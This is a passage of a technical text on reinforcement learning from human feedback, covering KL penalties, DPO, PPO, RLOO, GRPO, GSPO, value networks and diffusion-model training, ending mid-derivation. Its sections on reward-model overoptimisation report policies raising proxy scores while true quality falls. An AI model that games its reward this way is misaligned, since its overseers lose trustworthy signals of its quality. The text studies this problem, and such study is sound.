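$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R_\phi(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, training can subtract the penalty from each answer's score separately:

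$$R(c,x) = R_\phi(c,x) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}$$

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-ratio is 5 nats (natural-log units). The policy is then $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the reference model to give this answer. The penalty is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the reward is 1.5.

By the chain rule, the log-ratio of an autoregressive answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so each token can carry its own share of the penalty. The score arrives only with the last token, because the reward model judges finished answers. With invented probabilities for "She sells old books":

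| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.50 | 0.041 | 2.5 | −0.25 | | −0.25 |
| sells | 0.20 | 0.330 | −0.5 | +0.05 | | +0.05 |
| old | 0.10 | 0.037 | 1.0 | −0.10 | | −0.10 |
| books | 0.60 | 0.081 | 2.0 | −0.20 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Sum | | | 5.0 | −0.50 | 2.0 | 1.50 |

"Sells" receives a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The total log-ratio can be negative for a single answer, but its average over all the policy's answers can't be.

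Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue passages from novels, using a classifier of positive reviews as the reward. Two of its samples began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

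The same $\beta$ can lead to quite different KL divergences in different runs, so Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted $\beta$ during training. At each update, they raised it by up to 2% if the divergence was above a target and lowered it by up to 2% if the divergence was below.

### Distance from the start and distance from the last batch

Clipping is based on the change since the last batch, while the KL penalty is based on the difference from the reference model, so only the penalty grows as small changes accumulate. Suppose a token becomes 20% more probable with each batch, just reaching the usual clipping limit. After 20 batches it is 38 times as probable as at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty would by then subtract almost 0.4 points from the reward each time the policy produced that token.

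Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran PPO with no KL penalty in most of their experiments. The KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They note that PPO's own limits on policy change make this growth much slower but don't stop it.

The penalty can't replace clipping either. It is part of the reward, so it affects the policy only through the same gradient steps as the score, and one oversized step can damage the policy before a new batch shows the effect. For this reason, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tracks the policy's distance from the reference model separately from its distance from the policy that generated the batch. In its well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the distance from the reference model grew at first and then rose only slowly.

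### The best possible policy under the penalty

For any given scores, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{R_\phi(c,x)/\beta}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{R_\phi(c,x)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve the first equation for the score, which gives $R_\phi = \beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective for a policy $p$ cancels the reference probabilities:

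$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c) - \beta \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)}\right] = \beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p^*\big)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best policy.

The optimal policy reweights the answers the reference model already gives. Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer with a score of 0 90% of the time and a better answer with a score of 1 the other 10%. The better answer's share rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 99.96% with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer the reference model never gives stays at zero probability, whatever its score.

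Nobody can sample from this optimum directly, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers. Ziegler and colleagues approximated it for a small model by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, which is practical only when the KL divergence is small. After 2 million training samples, PPO was still clearly below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

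### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in the opposite direction. If every score function has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some score function, namely

$$R(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the loss for reward models gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

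$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +5 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The implied scores are 0.5 and −0.3, so the model predicts the person's choice with a probability of 69%. A gradient step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the prediction is worse, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

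DPO needs no separate reward model and no rollouts during training, but it needs the log-probabilities of complete answers. Text diffusion models have to use a substitute for these, such as the ELBO.

DPO and PPO have the same optimum if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but they can reach different policies when data is limited. DPO learns only from the answers in a fixed dataset, while PPO learns from scored answers that the current policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

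On a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. PPO with the true reward had the right objective, so at least part of DPO's lead must come from PPO optimising that objective less well in these runs.

### The first experiments with language models

Between 2019 and 2022, three OpenAI papers established the procedure of training a reward model on human choices and then running PPO with a KL penalty.

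| Year | Policy size (parameters) | Task | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 774 million | continuing stories, summarising | 5,000 (stories) and up to 60,000 (summaries) choices of the best of four |
| 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 choices between two |
| 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | following instructions | rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts |

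In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 human judgements per style to fine-tune GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the results to those of the original model 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one.

The summaries were less successful. The trained models copied 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in their news summaries from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from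 what the researchers wanted.

A programming error in the same project showed that the KL penalty does little to control the content of an answer. The error reversed the sign of the reward, while training still favoured natural language. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

Stiennon and colleagues responded to the labelling problem by training labellers closely, checking their work, and collecting judgements in large batches. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from human-written summaries. Longer summaries accounted for part of the gain, including about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter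 policy's lead over supervised training. The training took a lot of computation, with about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning of the 6.7-billion-parameter model alone.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general requests by training the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised training on 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to train the reward model. PPO then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Ranking nine answers to a prompt produces 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them as if they were independent. They fixed this by putting all pairs from one prompt in a single training example.

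Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the large GPT-3. The second comparison is better evidence for training on instructions in general than for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the example answers.

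The training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. A KL penalty alone did not prevent these declines. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced them by adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to text from its original training data.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

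Stiennon and colleagues had already seen over-optimisation, the main weakness of learned rewards. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first and then fell, while predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

Gao and colleagues measured it more precisely by replacing people with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges and defined the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and watched the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under PPO followed

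$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. According to this curve, the gold score peaks and then falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was $d(a - bd)$. The researchers chose this form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ peaked at a much smaller KL divergence than PPO, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for different methods.

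Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

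Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on their settings, which they mostly left at default values. Their gold model also resembles the proxies more than a person would, and its labels contained no noise.

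*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* provides some evidence for the penalty. It replaces the penalty with an entropy bonus, which encourages varied outputs without a reference model. With this bonus, higher learning rates led to rapid over-optimisation in Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, whereas training with a well-tuned KL penalty remained stable. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion models drifted about as far under the entropy bonus without collapsing immediately, so there is no single safe distance for all models.

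Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fits these results well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to test the finished model with new human judgements and safety tests instead of trusting its score.

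Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ and prove that the average gain is at most

$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

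where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $q$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit. More data helps, but slowly. With $q = 1$ and a large enough $K$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations.

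Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The bound accounts for a plateau but not for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy, so the rule has yet to be tested with PPO.

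## Assigning credit to tokens: the value network and its replacements

A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, but PPO's clipped objective needs an advantage for every token. The original solution is to train a value network to predict the reward while the answer is still being written. This network takes a lot of compute and is hard to train, so many newer algorithms leave it out and give all tokens in an answer the same advantage.

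### From one score to many advantages

The policy gradient works with raw scores, but it is noisy. If all answers to a prompt score between 2 and 3, every update raises the probability of the sampled answer, and good answers gain on bad ones only because their updates are larger. Subtracting a baseline of 2.5 gives the better answers a positive weight and the worse ones a negative weight. The average gradient stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one whatever the parameters are.

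The value network provides a separate baseline for each position. It reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the reward still to come. If $V_\ell$ is its prediction just before token $\ell$, the temporal-difference error

$$\delta_\ell = R_\ell + \gamma V_{\ell+1} - V_\ell$$

measures how much the outlook improved when the policy wrote that token. $R_\ell$ is the token's own reward, which is zero before the last token if we ignore the KL penalty. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 1 in RLHF, and the value after the last token is 0.

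Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these errors into an advantage by adding up the current error and all later ones, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$A_\ell = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{\ell+k}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Take an answer of three tokens with predicted values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, a final reward of 1 and $\gamma = 1$:

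| Token | Value before it | Reward | Error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The advantages are easiest to calculate from last to first. For $\lambda = 0.95$, the third is 0.1, the second is $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.395$, and the first is $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.395 = 0.475$.

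With $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the value before the token. This estimate is unbiased, but it varies with the random sampling of all later tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends on two neighbouring predictions and is only as accurate as they are. If the network had wrongly predicted 0.4 instead of 0.6 before the second token, the first token's advantage would be −0.1 with $\lambda = 0$, even though the answer earned the full reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it would be 0.465, almost the same as with the correct prediction.

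Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because collecting more data reduces noise but not bias. They developed the method for simulated robots, which receive rewards throughout a run, and found that intermediate values of $\lambda$ were a useful compromise. PPO for chat models kept the usual setting of 0.95.

### One iteration of PPO with four networks

PPO on a chat model uses the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. Training updates the first two and leaves the others frozen. One iteration goes as follows:

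1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The system stores the tokens and their log-probabilities, which will serve as the old policy's probabilities.
2. The reward model scores each answer, the reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same tokens, and the value network predicts a value at every position.
3. The system combines the scores with the KL penalty and calculates the advantages. It also calculates a target for each value prediction. All these numbers stay fixed until the end of the iteration.
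4. The system splits the batch into mini-batches. For each one, the policy recomputes the log-probabilities of the stored tokens, which gives the probability ratios, and takes a gradient step on the clipped objective. The value network recomputes its predictions and takes a step to reduce their squared distance from the targets.
5. The system discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

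PPO needs only the old policy's stored log-probabilities, so the old policy does not require a fifth network. However, the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that developers therefore typically recompute the old log-probabilities with the training software before the first update.

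ByteDance used a standard PPO setup as a baseline for *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Each batch had 8,192 prompts with one answer each, split into mini-batches of 512 for 16 updates. The value network had twice the policy's learning rate so that it could keep up with changes in the policy.

The two trained networks take up most of the memory. In a common setup with 16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser, a trained network needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, while a frozen network needs 2. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the trained ones need 112 gigabytes each and the frozen ones 14 each, or 252 gigabytes in total. This doesn't include the intermediate results of each forward pass. Leaving out the value network saves 44% of this total, as well as the computation needed to run and train it.

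### The whole answer as one action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't need a value network. PPO treats each token as an action and each partial answer as a new state. This suits games and robot simulations, where the environment reacts to each action and may give rewards along the way. In text generation, the next state is just the old one plus the chosen token, and the meaningful reward comes at the end, so the whole answer can be treated as a single action in response to the prompt.

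They also argue that noise is a smaller problem when fine-tuning a chat model than in PPO's original tasks. Unlike a robot policy that starts from random parameters, a chat model has already been trained extensively and puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so destructively large updates are less likely.

When the whole answer counts as one action, the method reduces to the basic policy gradient, REINFORCE, with $R(c,x) - b$ in place of the reward. Here $b$ is the baseline, and $R$ already includes the KL penalty for the whole answer. Because the answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, every token receives the same advantage. In the three-token example, a baseline of 0.5 gives each token an advantage of 0.5, whereas a value network with $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The last token gets too much credit in this answer, but such errors cancel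 out over many answers.

Ahmadian and colleagues recommend REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4 preferred to the reference answers.

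| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient per token, with value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, one action per answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Comparing the second and third rows tests the one-action view most directly. Treating the answer as one action improved the win rate by only 0.3 to 3 points, which supports the claim that this treatment loses nothing, but not the claim that it gains much. The method in the second row uses $\lambda = 1$ and omits PPO's clipping and probability ratio, and these changes account for most of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE.

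The PPO results may also understate what PPO can do. In the Llama dialogue experiment, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. A run that produces such short replies has probably gone wrong, so the 32-point margin over PPO there is weak evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would compare.

Two other findings support the argument better. The reward in PPO training rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 1, so relying more on the value network's predictions lowered the reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. However, both findings come from training with short answers and small policy changes, and neither condition holds for long mathematical reasoning.

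### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipped ratios, unlike RLOO. It drops the value network partly because the network takes extra memory and computation, and partly because it is hard to train one that predicts well at every earlier token if only the last token receives a score.

GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt and gives every token in answer $i$ the advantage

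$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other three, which is 1/3 for each 1 and 2/3 for each 0, giving +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two methods' advantages would differ only by a constant factor of $G/(G-1)$.

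That division matters more when the rewards are uneven. If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four answers have the same reward, the advantages are zero and there is nothing to learn from the group.

With a learned reward model, the division can also magnify meaningless differences. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. RLOO keeps the advantages near zero in this case, which is a reason to prefer it when the scores are noisy predictions of human preference.

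GRPO also takes the KL penalty out of the reward and subtracts it directly from the objective. For each token, the penalty is $\beta$ times

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - 1$$

where both probabilities are for that token given the tokens before it. On average over the policy's own tokens this equals the KL divergence, but it is never negative for an individual token. The token "sells", which earned a small bonus under PPO's penalty in the earlier example, has a ratio of $0.33/0.20 = 1.65$ and now costs $1.65 - 0.50 - 1 = 0.15$ times $\beta$.

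The original experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether GRPO is better than PPO. Training also updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect.

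*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that assigns credit more finely. A second kind of reward model scores each reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This version needs reliable scores for unfinished reasoning, which ordinary preference data doesn't provide.

### One ratio per token or one per answer

GRPO gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage but a separate probability ratio for each token. Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, consider this a mistake and propose group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). It uses the same advantages as GRPO but a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

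$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x \mid c)}\right)^{1/L}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. The difference affects both the weight of each token and what clipping removes. Suppose the token ratios in a good four-token answer are 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, GRPO drops the first token and weights the others by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. GSPO calculates one ratio of $1.08^{1/4} \approx 1.02$. It either gives all four tokens this weight or drops all four.

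Zheng and colleagues argue that importance weighting only works when averaged over many samples, whereas GRPO samples one token in each context. Its token weights therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers. They also argue that if the reward applies to the whole answer, the correction should too.

The exact correction for a whole answer, however, is the ratio without the root, which can be enormous, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01. Taking the root reduces it to 1.01 but makes the weighted average inexact. *VESPO* (2026) makes this criticism and describes token weights as a first-order approximation to the answer-level weight. GSPO and GRPO both introduce some bias to reduce noise.

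The root also makes the clipping interval very narrow, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 in GSPO's experiments. A 1,000-token answer reaches the upper limit when it has become 1.49 times as probable, and a 10,000-token answer when it has become about 55 times as probable. The same setting therefore lets the probability of a long answer change by a much larger factor than that of a short one.

The experiments compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with four updates per batch. GSPO improved more with the same amount of computation, both on competition mathematics and on two programming benchmarks, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

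The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same answer were different. These changes make the probability ratios of individual tokens fluctuate, while the probability of the whole answer is steadier. GRPO could train the model normally only if the system recorded the old choices and reused them. GSPO didn't need this step, and Zheng and colleagues suggest it may also tolerate the rounding differences that usually force developers to recompute the old log-probabilities.

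GSPO's advantage probably comes from what it clips rather than its weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same type of model with and without the answer-level weight, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is expected with the Qwen team's clipping interval, because the weight of any answer inside it differs from 1 by at most 0.04%. The result also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GRPO hardly needs its token weights but does need clipping.

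Dropping whole answers has drawbacks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that GSPO often needs conservative clipping limits, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit. A variant in the original GSPO paper allows different advantages for different tokens while keeping the shared ratio, but it requires a way to estimate each token's advantage.

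For an autoregressive model, both kinds of ratio come from the same token log-probabilities, so developers can choose between them purely by how well training goes. A diffusion model has no fixed order that would give each token one conditional probability, so developers must first decide whether the action is a token, a denoising step or the finished output. That decision determines which probabilities they must compute or approximate.

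### The case for keeping the value network

A value network can show where an answer went wrong. If a proof is correct for 900 tokens and then has a fatal error, GRPO lowers the probability of all its tokens. A good value network would predict a high reward up to the error and a low one afterwards, so only the tokens around the error would receive large negative advantages. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that PPO fails on long reasoning because of how developers train the value network, and that the failure can be fixed.

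Developers usually start the value network as a copy of the reward model, which has only learned to score complete answers and tends to give low scores to incomplete ones. The value network's predictions therefore rise as an answer gets longer, even when nothing has improved. Each rise counts as a positive error, and these errors add up to large advantages for early tokens. In experiments, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

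The other cause is $\lambda = 0.95$, which in standard PPO also determines the value network's training targets. The weight of the final reward in these targets shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so 100 tokens back only 0.6% of it is left. For tokens even earlier in the response, the network learns almost entirely from its own earlier predictions.

Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) first trains the value network alone, on answers from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the value targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues tested it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. When the limit was doubled, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. GRPO and VC-PPO scored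 almost the same on GPQA, a set of science questions (49.4% and 48.8%), and on programming problems, but most of the training data was mathematics.

In these runs, using $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well reduced the AIME score to 29.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues found $\lambda = 1$ best for preference training. The two results are compatible if reducing noise is worthwhile only when answers are long and the value network is accurate.

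VAPO, from the same company, adds five more changes. One sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The others include a higher upper clipping limit of 1.28 and an extra objective that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. The table compares versions of VAPO that each lack one change, along with DAPO, a GRPO variant without a value network.

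| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the value network first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without adapting λ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without imitating correct answers | 54 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| DAPO | 50 |

The three largest drops in score among the VAPO variants come from changes to the value network or to $\lambda$, so these components matter within this system. The lead over DAPO is harder to interpret, because DAPO's score comes from an earlier report and VAPO has additions unrelated to the value network. Without one of these, the imitation objective, VAPO leads by 4 points instead of 10. Like GRPO, VAPO samples a group of answers per prompt (16 in this case), but it also needs memory for a value network.

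Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, find a different weakness in group baselines. A fixed budget of $B$ rollouts can cover many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. With $m$ answers per prompt, the noise in the gradient is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between prompts. Using eight answers per prompt instead of one multiplies the second part by eight. GRPO needs several answers for an accurate baseline, so it has to accept some of this extra noise.

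Their method, POISE, trains a small linear model to predict the policy's reward on a prompt from the policy's internal activations, so it doesn't need a second large network. POISE samples two answers and uses the activations from each to set the baseline for the other, so that neither baseline depends on the answer it applies to. The small model was often more accurate than a separate full-size value network that was given only the prompt. With the same computation, POISE outperformed DAPO on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters across six areas of reasoning.

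POISE still gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage, so its results support learning the baseline rather than assigning credit token by token. The VC-PPO, VAPO and POISE experiments all used automatic checks, so they do not show whether a better value network would help with human preferences.

### Which algorithms developers use now

Group baselines are now common in training models for reasoning and in training agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Choi and colleagues count GRPO and its variants among the most widely used algorithms for training with automatic checks. Qwen calls GSPO its "algorithmic cornerstone" and credits it with improvements in the Qwen3 models of 2025. *ACLArena* (2026) used GSPO in every stage of training its agents, and *Glasseek* (2026) based its search agent's training on it.

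There is less evidence on preference training, and it doesn't favour a single algorithm. The Qwen team tested GSPO on mathematics and programming but does not say which algorithm it used for human preferences. Çağatan and colleagues treat GRPO's advantage estimates as standard for reasoning and RLOO's as standard for preference alignment. Their RLHF experiment used RLOO with two answers per prompt and kept PPO's clipped ratio.

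Some developers use DPO for preferences and reserve reinforcement learning for tasks that can be checked automatically. Choi and colleagues started from OLMo 3 models with "DPO" in their names, which indicates that the models had already been through DPO training. PPO with a full value network may still be used in preference training, but it is no longer the obvious default.

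## Treating each denoising step as an action in image models

An image diffusion model can't give the probability of a finished picture, but the probability of each denoising step has an exact formula, because each step of the common random sampler is a draw from a bell curve. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used this formula to adapt PPO to image models in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and called the method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

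### One decision or many

One option is to treat the prompt as the situation and the finished image as a single action. An earlier method, reward-weighted regression (RWR), fits this framing. It generates images, scores them, and retrains the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss, giving higher-scoring images more weight. That loss corresponds to a bound on an image's log-likelihood, much like the ELBO for text, so RWR maximises the average reward only very approximately.

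DDPO splits the same process into $T$ decisions:

| Element | In DDPO |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ and fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$ in every coordinate |
| Reward | $R(c,x_0)$ after the last step and 0 before it |

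The policy gradient then becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(c,x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

where the average runs over denoising trajectories from the current model. This is the exact gradient of the average reward of finished images, although their likelihood appears nowhere in it. Each trajectory ends in one image, so averaging the reward over trajectories gives the same result as averaging it over images. By the chain rule, the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its steps.

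### The ratio as a difference of squared distances

The log-probability of a Gaussian draw is a constant minus the squared distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance. The variance is the same under the old and new policies, so the constants cancel and the log-ratio for a step is

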